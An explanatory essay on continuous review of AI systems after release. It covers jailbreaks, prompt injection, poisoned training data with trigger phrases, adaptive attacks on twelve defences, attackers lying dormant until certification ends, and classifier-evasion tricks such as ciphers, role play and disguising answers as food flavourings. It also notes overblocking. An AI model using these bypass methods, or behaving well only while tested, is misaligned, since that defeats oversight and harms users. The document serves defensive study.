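# Keeping AI systems resilient to new attacks and new capabilities through continuous review

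## Why one approval does not keep an AI system safe

Continuous review of an AI system means checking it repeatedly after release, and changing or withdrawing it when the checks find a new danger. The usual alternative is a single approval, in which a developer, a customer or a regulator tests the system once, decides that it is safe enough, and lets it run. That decision is only as reliable as the tests, and the testers could try only the attacks they knew, on the version they had, for the uses they expected.

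These systems are mostly large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and answer requests in ordinary language. Many now work as agents, which means they can also use tools, for example to browse the web, run code or send email. Developers add safeguards, which are any measures meant to prevent harmful use or behaviour.

### How people attack AI systems

An adversarial attack is an input or action intended to make an AI system fail or misbehave. The best-known kind is the jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Developers train chatbots to refuse some requests, such as those for help making a weapon. Many also add a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that reads requests and answers and blocks the harmful ones. An attacker looks for wording that gets past both the training and the classifier, perhaps by presenting the request as a scene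 in a novel.

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces hand-made jailbreaks to two weaknesses (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). Sometimes a model's training to follow instructions conflicts with its training to refuse, and the attacker strengthens the model's tendency to follow instructions. In other cases, the safety training covered a narrower range of inputs than the general training, so the model can understand requests in forms it never learned to refuse.

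In a prompt injection, the attacker doesn't have to talk to the model. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page that contains instructions written for the model, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. According to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026), instructions on a web page could make Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, send a user's chats and personal information to an attacker.

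An attack can begin much earlier, with poisoned training data. Developers gather text from across the web, and an attacker who controls some of those pages can plant examples that teach the model to misbehave whenever a chosen phrase appears. Vassilev and colleagues describe phrases that act as a universal jailbreak, one that works on most harmful requests in a domain. The attacker may need to poison only a small share of the data, and the trigger can survive later safety training. A tester who does not know the phrase sees a well-behaved model and approves it.

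### Robustness and resilience

Engineers can respond to attacks by making them fail or by limiting the damage from those that succeed. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) has a separate word for each. Robustness is a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances", a definition taken from an international standard. Resilience is "the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event", and NIST also counts a system as resilient if it can "degrade safely and gracefully" when necessary. NIST defines security to include resilience and also cover avoiding attacks and protecting against them.

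For attacks, robustness is the ability to keep working correctly during one, and resilience is the ability to limit damage, recover and adapt once one has succeeded or conditions have changed. A chatbot that refuses a jailbreak is robust against it. If the jailbreak works on Monday, the company shows resilience by noticing it, cutting off the accounts involved and closing the gap by Thursday. Resilience depends on logs, people on duty and the authority to switch things off, and testing a model before release reveals little about these.

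*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) argues mathematically that no system can be made so robust that resilience hardly matters. The argument adapts Kurt Gödel's proof that no finite set of rules can derive every truth of mathematics. In it, a policy sorts all possible prompts into acceptable and forbidden ones, and a checker is any fixed procedure that accepts a statement about forbidden prompts only when it can verify a proof of that statement. The theorem is that every such checker fails to accept some true statement about forbidden prompts.

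The proof starts from the fact that there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, since anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless words. For any large number n, only finitely many programs are n bits or shorter, and each prints at most one prompt, so infinitely many forbidden prompts have no program that short. If the checker could certify this about even one of them, a simple search program could go through the forbidden prompts and the possible proofs in order of length until the checker certified a case, then print that prompt. The search program has to store little besides n, which takes about log₂ n bits, so for large n it is far shorter than n bits. It would therefore print a prompt that no program of that length can print, which is a contradiction. So the checker never certifies any such case, although infinitely many of them are true. Vassilev gives a second version for real systems,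 which accept prompts of limited length.

The theorem does not by itself show that some jailbreak always works. The fact that the checker cannot certify is about how short a program can print the prompt, and a filter can block the prompt without that information. A filter that blocked everything, for example, would stop every attack. The broader conclusion also requires that a useful system must accept most of what people type, that human language offers endless ways to disguise a purpose, and that nobody can test every string that fits into a modern model's input. Vassilev argues for the last two premises separately, and the conclusion seems to depend mostly on them. Vassilev and colleagues also cite an older result that points to the same conclusion: if a model has any probability of showing some unwanted behaviour, a prompt exists that will trigger it.

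So the practical conclusion looks sound even to a reader who is unsure about the theorem. NIST announced the work in June 2026 and used it to argue against a "one and done" model of security. It recommends constant red-teaming (attacking a system on its owner's behalf), continuous updates against the prompts this finds, and operations that limit the impact of an attack and recover quickly. The aim is to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford. According to Vassilev, updating helps because the proof doesn't show how to find a working prompt, and a prompt that beat the old rules may fail against the new ones.

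### How an approval goes out of date

Vassilev and colleagues write that evaluations measure a model's weaknesses "at a particular moment in time". An approval can become outdated because attackers learn, the system changes, or the world around it changes.

Attackers outnumber testers and have more time. They can also design or adjust an attack using knowledge of the defence it targets, and these adaptive attacks have broken many published defences. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 300 works on AI governance, found that defences built for fixed attacks often do worse against adaptive or unfamiliar ones. Even the official list of attacks goes out of date quickly. The 2025 catalogue gave the security of agents a section of less than a page. About twenty months later, on 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor that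 concentrates on agents and has a separate index of attacks on them.

The system itself rarely stays the same. Its developer trains it further, connects it to new tools, or sells it to customers who use it for something else. Suppose a team approves an assistant that can only write text, reasoning that a prompt injection would at worst produce a bad summary. A year later, the company lets the assistant read and send email. The same injection can now forward private emails to a stranger, even though the model has not changed. Smaller technical changes matter too. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which an attacker prepares a model that appears harmless at full precision but becomes harmful once a user compresses it to run on cheaper hardware.

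Often the developer cannot see such changes, because a customer makes them. Who should then test again is still unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) brought together more than 400 participants in May, and the agency's list of work still to do includes clarifying responsibilities among developers, deployers and users. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US agencies now use where most people write AI.)

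An approval can also become outdated while the system and its uses stay the same, because the other tools available to attackers change. A team may have approved a model because breaking it would take an expert several weeks. If attackers acquire an AI that does the work overnight, that reasoning no longer holds. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a podcast episode from September 2026, covers the training of AI attackers by trial and error. It also covers jailbreaks that researchers found on small open-weight models and that then worked on leading commercial systems. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, so attackers can study its inner workings at leisure and try what they find on closed systems. One company's release can therefore weaken another's safeguards.

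A change in the baseline should also sometimes lead reviewers to loosen a restriction. If a capability becomes freely available elsewhere, restricting it in one product protects fewer people than before, while false positives, the harmless requests that a safeguard blocks, still burden honest users.

### The exposure window

How much harm a new flaw does depends on how long it stays open. The exposure window runs from the time when someone can first exploit the flaw until its fix is in force, and it is a sum:

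exposure window = time to detect + time to decide + time to fix + time to deploy

Suppose a jailbreak leads to 20 harmful uses of a chatbot a day. The company takes 10 days to detect it, 3 days to decide what to do, and 2 days to fix the flaw and deploy the fix. The jailbreak therefore works for 15 days and leads to 300 harmful uses. Halving the time to fix and deploy would save one day and prevent 20 harmful uses, while halving the time to detect the flaw would save five days and prevent 100.

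A day saved is worth the same at any step, so the longest step offers the most to gain unless shortening it is unusually expensive. The constant rate of 20 harmful uses a day is probably too low, since people share jailbreaks that work. If the daily number instead starts at 20 and grows by 20 each day, the 15 days add up to 2,400 harmful uses, 1,300 of them in the last five days.

A company can also reduce the harm before it has a fix. In the original example, suppose that an employee on duty may switch off the affected feature as soon as the company learns of the flaw. Harmful uses then stop at 200, but every honest user also loses the feature for the five days the company takes to decide, repair and deploy. Whether switching it off is worthwhile depends on what the feature does and how bad the 100 avoided uses would have been.

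An AI system can remain exposed long after someone reports a flaw. In the Grok case, SC Media reported that the company had heard of the flaw in June and that the chatbot was still leaking data in August, at least a month later. Other periods of exposure are hard to measure. With poisoned training data, exposure begins on the day of release, perhaps long before anyone uses the trigger phrase. With an open-weight model, it may never end, because the developer cannot recall or patch the copies that people have downloaded.

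### What a review body consists of

Somebody has to do the deciding. A review body is a group with the duty to judge whether a system may keep running as it is, and some power to act on that judgement. It may be a team inside a company, a government agency or a board of outsiders. Five features make it possible to compare bodies as different as these:

- what triggers a review, such as a user's complaint, a test score that crosses a line, or a date in the calendar
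- what the body can see: published test results only, or also logs, internal reports and the model itself
- who decides, and whether one person can do so at night or a committee has to meet
- what it can order, from a written recommendation to a shutdown
- how an order is reversed, meaning who can lift it and on what evidence

A weakness in one feature can make the others ineffective. A body with the power to shut a system down will act late if it learns of flaws from the news. If it reads every log but can only make recommendations, it depends on others to act. Rules for ending a suspension are easy to neglect. Without them, officials have a reason to hesitate before suspending a system, and the company can't know what it must fix.

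Most of these features appear in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The agencies advise developers to set criteria and severity scores for incidents and near-misses, which gives them a trigger. Monitors and a channel for outside reports determine what developers can detect. The agencies also ask for mechanisms to rapidly block, contain or terminate an agent's activity, and for a check that containment works before the activity resumes. They recommend a written policy that sets responses to defined scenarios, with automated enforcement, so that part of the decision is made before an incident, without time pressure.

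The guidance covers agents that take significant actions without instruction. This excludes agents hijacked through prompt injection, because NIST, NSA and CISA count their actions as instructed by the attacker. A company that based its procedures on this definition alone would have a plan for an agent that acts without instruction but would still need one for an agent that an outsider has hijacked.

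### Monitoring, periodic review and emergency review

Continuous monitoring means collecting evidence while a system runs. Jiang and colleagues recommend that organisations log prompt injections, track how often attacks succeed, and have procedures for escalating incidents and installing patches. Monitoring shortens the time it takes to detect a problem, but someone still has to decide how to respond. If a warning doesn't reach anyone with the authority to do that, the time between detection and repair is no shorter.

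In a periodic review, a body re-examines the whole system at fixed intervals. This suits slow changes, such as a rival's release that shifts the baseline or a series of small updates, each too small to set off an alarm. It is a poor way to catch a new jailbreak. If the body meets every three months and has no other source of information, a flaw that appears at a random time will go unexamined for about six weeks on average.

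An emergency review begins with an event and has to reach a decision within hours or a few days of the evidence appearing. It can lead to a decision like the suspension of Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The people deciding will usually have incomplete evidence, perhaps a single working attack and no idea how many others know of it. They will sometimes suspend a system that was safe enough, so a quick way to reverse a suspension is as important as the power to order one.

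## What a safety test can prove when attackers adapt

A safety test usually produces a number, such as the share of attacks that got past a safeguard. How useful that number is depends on who chose the attacks. If the tester took them from a published collection, the safeguard's developers may have prepared for those attacks, and a real attacker has no reason to use only those.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

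In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere used adaptive attacks to test twelve existing defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Earlier tests had put attackers' success rate near zero for most of these defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

The twelve defences work in four different ways:

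- Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO add text to what the model reads. Spotlighting marks the text that the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any untrusted material, and RPO adds a passage that an algorithm has tuned to prevent harmful answers.
- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model further on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate detectors that screen what goes into the model or comes out of it.
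- Data Sentinel and MELON rely on a hidden check. Data Sentinel gives a model a secret dummy task and treats the input as hostile if the model fails to do it. MELON runs an agent a second time without the user's request and looks for actions that occur in both runs.

The earlier tests mostly used a fixed list of old attack prompts, or a general-purpose attack program that had little computing power and wasn't adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues instead used a loop in which the attacker proposes some text, scores how the defended system responds, and uses the best attempts to write the next ones. They ran several versions of this loop. In one, a language model read how each defence worked and then learned by trial and error. In another, a language model kept rewriting promising attempts, with up to 800 tries per scenario. The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 participants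 and $20,000 in prizes.

The table shows results for the rewriting method on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks for testing agents against prompt injection. The agent runs on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, except in the MetaSecAlign row, because MetaSecAlign is itself a model.

| Defence | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
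| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| MetaSecAlign | 5% | 96% | 73% |
| Protect AI Detector | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |

On other benchmarks, adaptive attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and every time against Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel.

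A fixed test can make even an undefended system look secure. The fixed attacks never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, when it had no added defence, but adaptive attacks succeeded in 75% of scenarios. Of the defences in the table, PIGuard resisted attacks best, but an agent protected by it completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, so PIGuard may stop some attacks only because it also blocks legitimate work.

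People still did better than the programs. In each of 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one contestant succeeded, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison favours the people somewhat, since up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the search had one run.

Nasr and colleagues left out one family of defences, in which an agent commits to its plan before it reads any untrusted data. Injected text can't add a step to such a plan, so the attack would have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. These designs suit only some tasks, because an agent often has to read something before it knows what to do next. The experiment shows that success against old attacks was very poor evidence of success against new ones, but it doesn't show that every possible defence fails.

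One working attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed attempt proves only that the attackers in that test didn't find one with the effort they made.

### Why a longer test does not help

A tester might respond by running more trials and doing the statistics properly. Suppose a system goes through 300 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.01. The tester can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. (Statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three: with no failures in n trials, the upper bound is roughly 3/n.)

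That bound applies to the process that produced the 300 trials. If an attacker waits until trial 301 to interfere, a different process produces the later results, and the bound does not apply to them.

Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, turns this point into a theorem. It rests on these assumptions:

- The attacker can stay inactive, and an inactive attacker leaves no trace. Everything the tester observes then has exactly the same probabilities as it would in an unattacked system.
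- The attacker can see when the tester issues the certificate, and still has access afterwards.
- Nobody can revoke the certificate, and nobody inspects the system once it has one.

The theorem puts no limit on the tester's skill. The tester may choose each trial in the light of earlier ones, make secret random choices and use any statistical method. Let H be the number of uses after the certificate, p_clean the failure rate of the unattacked system and v the higher failure rate during an attack. Let 1 − γ be the lowest acceptable probability that an unattacked system passes. Then the attacker can achieve

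expected extra failures ≥ H × (v − p_clean) × (1 − γ)

Before the certificate is issued, the tester's observations follow the same probabilities whether or not an attacker is waiting, so a compromised system passes exactly as often as a clean one, however many trials the test includes. After the certificate is issued, each use of the compromised system fails with probability v instead of p_clean.

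In the example, suppose the system never fails when left alone, so it always passes. It then goes into service for 1,000 uses, and the attacker can make half of them fail. That is 500 failures on average, while someone relying on the 1% bound would have expected no more than about 10. With 3,000 clean trials, the bound tightens to 0.1%, but the attacker still causes 500 failures. A stricter test reduces this number only if it also rejects more of the clean systems.

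Singh tried the strategy on AgentDojo's banking tasks. All 48 simulated systems received their certificates. Singh then continued each one twice from the same point, once with the attack on and once with it off. The attacked versions broke a security rule in 96 of 192 tasks, and the others in none of 191.

An attacker may be able to infer when testing has ended even if the tester keeps the moment of certification secret. In another experiment, a language model controlling the attack saw only a noisy signal, which read "review" 80% of the time during testing and 20% of the time afterwards. On average, the model put the probability that testing was over at 7% during the test and 74% after it. There were 2.07 violations per run with this signal, compared with 1.41 when the signal was a coin toss. Some outcomes were missing, and if they all went against the hypothesis, the data would also fit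 no increase. The evidence that the model could work out when testing had ended is therefore stronger than the evidence that this helped it do more damage.

The assumption of perfect imitation is hard to meet, because an attacker who has to try out an intervention beforehand, or whose tampering slightly changes normal behaviour, may leave something for a tester to find. A trigger phrase planted in training data comes close to meeting the assumption. A jailbreak that someone invents after release has much the same effect without any concealment, because it didn't exist when the tester ran the trials.

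A review body can do most about the last assumption, that the certificate is final.

### What an alarm guarantees

Singh also analyses a monitor that keeps counting failures after release and shuts the system down for good when there are too many. The reviewers first choose a reference failure rate p₀ that they will tolerate. After each use, the monitor compares how well the record so far fits p₀ with how well it fits a range of higher rates. After t uses with K failures, the comparison for one higher rate r is

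(r / p₀)ᴷ × ((1 − r) / (1 − p₀))ᵗ⁻ᴷ

Each failure raises this number and each success lowers it. The monitor averages the numbers for all the higher rates and stops the system when the average reaches 1/α, where α is the chance of a false alarm that the reviewers accept. If they accept a 5% chance, the threshold is 20.

This gives two guarantees. If nobody attacks and the failure rate stays at or below p₀, the chance of a shutdown over the whole period of H uses is at most α. And whatever an attacker does, even one who can read the monitor's current value, the number of failures beyond the tolerated rate stays below

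√( ½ × H × (ln(H/α) + ε) ) + 1, where ε = (1 − p₀) / (4p₀)

With a tolerated failure rate of 1% and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the formula caps excess failures at about 133 in 1,000 uses, 431 in 10,000 and 4,560 in a million. Without a monitor, an attacker who makes half of all uses fail would cause about 490, 4,900 and 490,000 excess failures over the same numbers of uses. The cap grows roughly with the square root of the number of uses, so the worst-case rate of excess failures falls as the planned period of service gets longer.

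In live trials of 24 tasks each, the monitor cut the average number of violations from 12 to 3.81, even though the attacker knew the monitor's rule and current value. It raised no alarms in 48 runs without an attack. Part of the reduction came from ending runs early, after about 12 tasks on average. But violations per completed task also fell, from 0.50 to about 0.31.

Even with this guarantee, an attacker who stays at the tolerated failure rate may never set off the alarm. At 1%, that allows 10,000 failures in a million uses. The guarantee also doesn't limit how severe each failure is, so it offers little protection where a single failure could kill people. And the monitor needs a reliable record of what failed. A bank can notice a payment to the wrong account, but if a chatbot explains how to make a weapon, the exchange will look successful in its logs unless another safeguard recognises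 the answer as harmful.

The proof also holds only if the shutdown is permanent. A real review body would want a way to restart a system after a false alarm or a repair, and the theorem doesn't cover restarted systems.

### Measuring what an attack costs

If a determined attacker can break every system, a pass-or-fail test can't show whether systems are getting harder to break. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had broken every system they tried. But over six months, the time they needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models.

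Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. The difficulty matters at least as much to someone deciding whether a system may stay in service, and NIST's approach depends on making attacks harder.

FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, published a measure of this kind in July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. The techniques include ways to frame, disguise or follow up a request, and there are more than 100 million possible combinations. The group tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced attacker put together.

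They tested these against 360 attacker goals, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half of the goals are technical questions whose answers are dangerous in themselves, and half state a harmful aim openly. A jailbreak counts as universal in a domain if it gets a usable harmful answer for at least 75% of the goals, or 54 of 72. To save money, they first tried each combination on 8 goals per domain and dropped it if it failed on more than half. They repeated this with 24 goals, then ran the remaining combinations on the full set.

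| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Someone with a few hundred dollars could find a reusable attack on two of the four models. A malicious user refused by one chatbot can go to another, so the capable model that is cheapest to attack matters a great deal for public safety.

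The dollar figures are less exact than they look. The $58 is the group's spending on testing Grok divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also estimated what an attacker would spend to find just one, giving less weight to jailbreaks that are variants of the same idea. By that method, finding one costs $102 to $206 for Grok, in the four domains where it was jailbroken, and $307 to $581 for Gemini. An attacker who skipped the quick first check would spend up to $954 on Grok and $6,200 on Gemini.

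These changes reorder the domains but not the four models. In FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), cyberattacks are Grok's cheapest domain to break, at $24. In the other estimate, they are the most expensive of the four domains that broke, probably because many of the successful jailbreaks were near-copies of one another.

For the two models that didn't break, the group used the rule of three again. If none of 1,000 combinations works, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 3 in 1,000 combinations of that kind would work, and an attacker would need to try more than 330 on average to find one. Multiplying that number by the cost of each try gives the lower bound. The bound depends partly on the size of the test. Twice as many failed combinations would have doubled it. It can't show which of the two models is stronger, and like any such bound, it covers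 only attacks from the same pool.

That pool leaves out the attacks that Nasr and colleagues found so effective. Timm and colleagues excluded every method that adapts to the target's responses, because running those across 360 goals would have cost too much. They expect such methods to do best against the models that resisted everything else. In the Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive Adam Gleave estimates that a determined expert needs weeks to break the strongest models. The leaderboard doesn't measure how long such an expert would need.

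Gleave nevertheless thinks that defenders now have the advantage in one area, which is stopping chatbots from giving long, detailed help with harmful requests. Gleave had argued the opposite for most of a decade. This view can be reconciled with the twelve broken defences, because Nasr and colleagues mostly attacked defences one at a time, whereas the strongest commercial systems combine several, including safety classifiers that their developers have improved for more than a year. Nasr and colleagues did find that stacking detectors failed to stop their attacks. But if extra layers make an attack take weeks instead of minutes, they still protect against most people.

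Timm and colleagues list other limits. Their automated graders missed about 24% of the real jailbreaks in a sample that people had checked, so the true counts are probably higher. The graders judged whether an answer was specific and on topic, but not whether it was correct. The tests also covered only plain conversations without tools, which leaves out much of what agents do.

The estimates count fees for using the models and assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. More importantly, they give the price of *finding* a jailbreak. Someone who copies a working one from a forum pays almost nothing. A high price therefore delays attackers, and the length of the delay depends on whether people who find jailbreaks share them and how fast the developer responds.

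A falling cost estimate can warn reviewers before a system fails, whereas a pass-or-fail test would give its first warning only when the system failed. Reviewers could decide in advance to reopen an approval whenever the estimate for any domain drops below a set amount. This would catch new attack methods even when the model hasn't changed.

### Results from November 2026

The security company Gray Swan has tested several newer models from OpenAI and Google. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, this was 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, it was 5.7% and 6.2%. These figures are compatible with FAR.AI's zeros for an earlier OpenAI model because Gray Swan counts a single harmful answer as a break, while a universal jailbreak has to work on three quarters of a domain.

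Gray Swan also pays the public to attack models. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported that the relaunched contest has $300,000 in prizes. Between 16 and 27 November, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and broke them 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. Of the 24 ranked models, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, at 0.3% of attempts, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, at 11.4%.

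Even a 0.3% success rate matters when an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 230 attempts on the hardest model and after 6 on the easiest. Real attempts aren't independent, because people learn from failures and abandon hopeless ideas. Skill also varies, and only 1,179 of the participants managed any break, so the average success rate probably understates what the best participants can do.

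FAR.AI left open-weight models out of the first leaderboard while it works out a fair standard for them. According to Cognitive Revolution, it has never needed more than a few hours to break one. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI found that attackers with little skill got past the safeguards of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 98 to 100% of attempts. A public jailbreak for the previous version still worked unchanged.

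### Training to the test

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards together with the leaderboard. The standard requires that none of the listed techniques, alone or in combination, reliably get a model to help with the five kinds of harm. One may object that developers can prepare for a fixed standard. They could train their models to resist the 67 listed techniques and pass without making them any safer against a new one.

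There is evidence that this happens. MetaSecAlign's developers trained it on known kinds of attack, and it did well against fixed attacks but badly against adaptive ones. The leaderboard contains a milder example, in which developers seem to have worked hardest on the domain they expected others to check. Grok and Gemini both resisted every random combination in biology but broke in the four other domains. Gleave attributes this partly to the technical difficulty of separating harmful from harmless chemistry, but also to developers' voluntary commitments, which concentrated on biology. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the expert's biological jailbreaks fell from 10 to none, while the numbers in the other domains stayed similar or rose.

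FAR.AI responds that the standard is a minimum. The launch post calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health", and Timm and colleagues promise to revise the standard as attacks and defences change. Even if a pass isn't informative, a failure shows that a model is vulnerable to attacks that competitors already block. Memorising the test would also be difficult, because it has more than 100 million combinations and FAR.AI held some attacks back. A developer who trained against all the attacks would at least have blocked the methods that unskilled attackers use most.

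This reply is convincing about failures, but for passes its strength depends on how quickly the revisions come. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had already passed when the standard appeared, so version 1.0 can't detect whether later versions of either model become somewhat weaker. It would need adaptive attacks for that. Revision also makes results harder to track, because a price measured under a new version isn't comparable with one measured under the old. FAR.AI could address this by running both versions on the same models for a while.

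Gray Swan also reduces the problem by keeping its test questions private and collecting new attacks through its contests. Keeping the questions private makes it harder to train to the test, but outsiders have to trust the company that wrote the test.

A developer can also do well on a robustness test by blocking too much. Gleave recalls asking Claude Fable 5 how sake is fermented and being passed to an older model because the question looked like biology. FAR.AI's cost estimate would not penalise this overblocking. On 1 December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that tests both whether refusals hold under common attack techniques and whether models still answer harmless requests. With both measurements, a reviewer can tell a better safeguard from one that only refuses more often.

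## How Anthropic's safety classifiers are updated against new jailbreaks

Nasr and colleagues attacked defences that stayed the same throughout the test. A company that runs a live service can change its defences during an attack, and Anthropic does this largely by retraining its safety classifiers. A classifier only has to tell harmful exchanges from harmless ones, so Anthropic can replace it without changing how the main model writes, codes or reasons.

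### From written rules to a new classifier

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic builds a classifier. An update repeats some or all of the same steps:

1. Staff write rules in plain English, which Anthropic calls a constitution, for what the classifier should allow and what it should block. The rules on chemical weapons allow questions about common medications or school chemistry and forbid help with buying or purifying restricted chemicals.
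2. A language model writes requests and answers that fit each rule. This model has no safety training, because an ordinary one would refuse to write the harmful examples.
3. Software translates and paraphrases the examples and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks. A language model also invents new attacks from descriptions of old ones.
4. Engineers train the classifier on all of this, together with harmless requests collected from contractors.
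5. They set a threshold, the score above which the classifier blocks. They first decide how many harmless requests they can accept blocking, then choose the threshold that catches the most attacks within that limit.
6. They run the classifier on real users' conversations to see how often it would refuse, and release it if the result is acceptable.

The first step in an update depends on the attack. If people are extracting a kind of dangerous information that the rules don't mention, staff have to change the rules first. If the rules already forbid the information and only the way of disguising the request is new, staff can leave the rules alone and add examples of the disguise to the training data.

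The software around the classifier needs testing too. In an early trial, a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) after the classifier had flagged an answer, which made it seem that one participant had found a universal jailbreak.

### Learning a new jailbreak from one example

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether a developer can block variants of a new jailbreak after seeing only a few uses of it. For each of six kinds of jailbreak, they gave five defences a few successful examples. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each kind, applying the same trick to other harmful requests, and the defences also learned from these.

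The researchers tested the defences on new attacks of the same kinds and on unseen variants. For example, a defence that had learned from requests in a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet, was tested on requests in Morse code. The best defence, a retrained input classifier, needed one example of each kind of jailbreak to cut the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 240 and that of unseen variants by a factor of more than 15. Most of this improvement came from the imitations. Without them, both sorts of attack succeeded about 12% of the time on average, compared with about 1.3% with the full set. The retraining hardly increased refusals of harmless requests.

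The experiment counted examples rather than hours, despite the paper's title. The researchers assumed that the developer would notice a successful jailbreak by examining answers after sending them. The experiment therefore shows that the time to fix, one part of the exposure window, can be short, but it doesn't measure the time to detect. The researchers also chose the variants in advance, so the attacks weren't adaptive. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know the method may learn to exploit it. They also consider it a poor main defence where a single harmful answer could cause great damage, because the developer learns from attacks that have already worked.

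### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Three of the five researchers went on to work on Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic published in early 2025. The training data includes many imitated and invented jailbreaks, so the classifier should recognise some attacks before anyone uses them on the live service.

The first generation used two classifiers. One checked the request, and the other scored the answer after each token so it could cut off a harmful answer partway through. Sharma and colleagues built a prototype and invited 405 people to attack it for prizes of up to $15,000. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more. Nobody found a jailbreak that worked on all ten questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail an unguarded model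 would give to count as a success. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it too strict to release.

A less strict version reduced refusals. Anthropic tested it with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, and 4.4% succeeded, compared with 86% without classifiers. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and 0.38 percentage points to its refusal rate. Anthropic measured the refusal increase on a sample of 5,000 conversations, where it amounted to about 19 extra refusals, too few to be statistically significant. The contest results apply to the strict prototype, which people attacked, whereas Anthropic had tested the less strict version only with automated attacks.

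The public then attacked a model guarded by classifiers in February 2025. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people who got it to answer at least one of eight questions spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got it to answer all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The successful methods included ciphers, role play and replacing the name of a nerve agent with "water".

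The challenge favoured the attackers. An automatic grader told them at once whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to follow the answer's instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. On a live service, it could have investigated accounts that kept triggering them and retrained the classifiers on what it found. That might have stopped the four, but the challenge didn't test it.

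### The second generation

In later testing, Anthropic found two weaknesses in the design. Attackers could split a harmful request into fragments, for example by scattering it through computer code, and have the model put it back together. They could also have the model disguise its answer, for example by calling chemicals "food flavorings". A classifier that checked only the answer would then treat it as harmless text about food.

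These disguises made the model less capable. Its accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 74% to 49% in one attack and to 32% in another. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) warns, based on this difference, that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's capability less.

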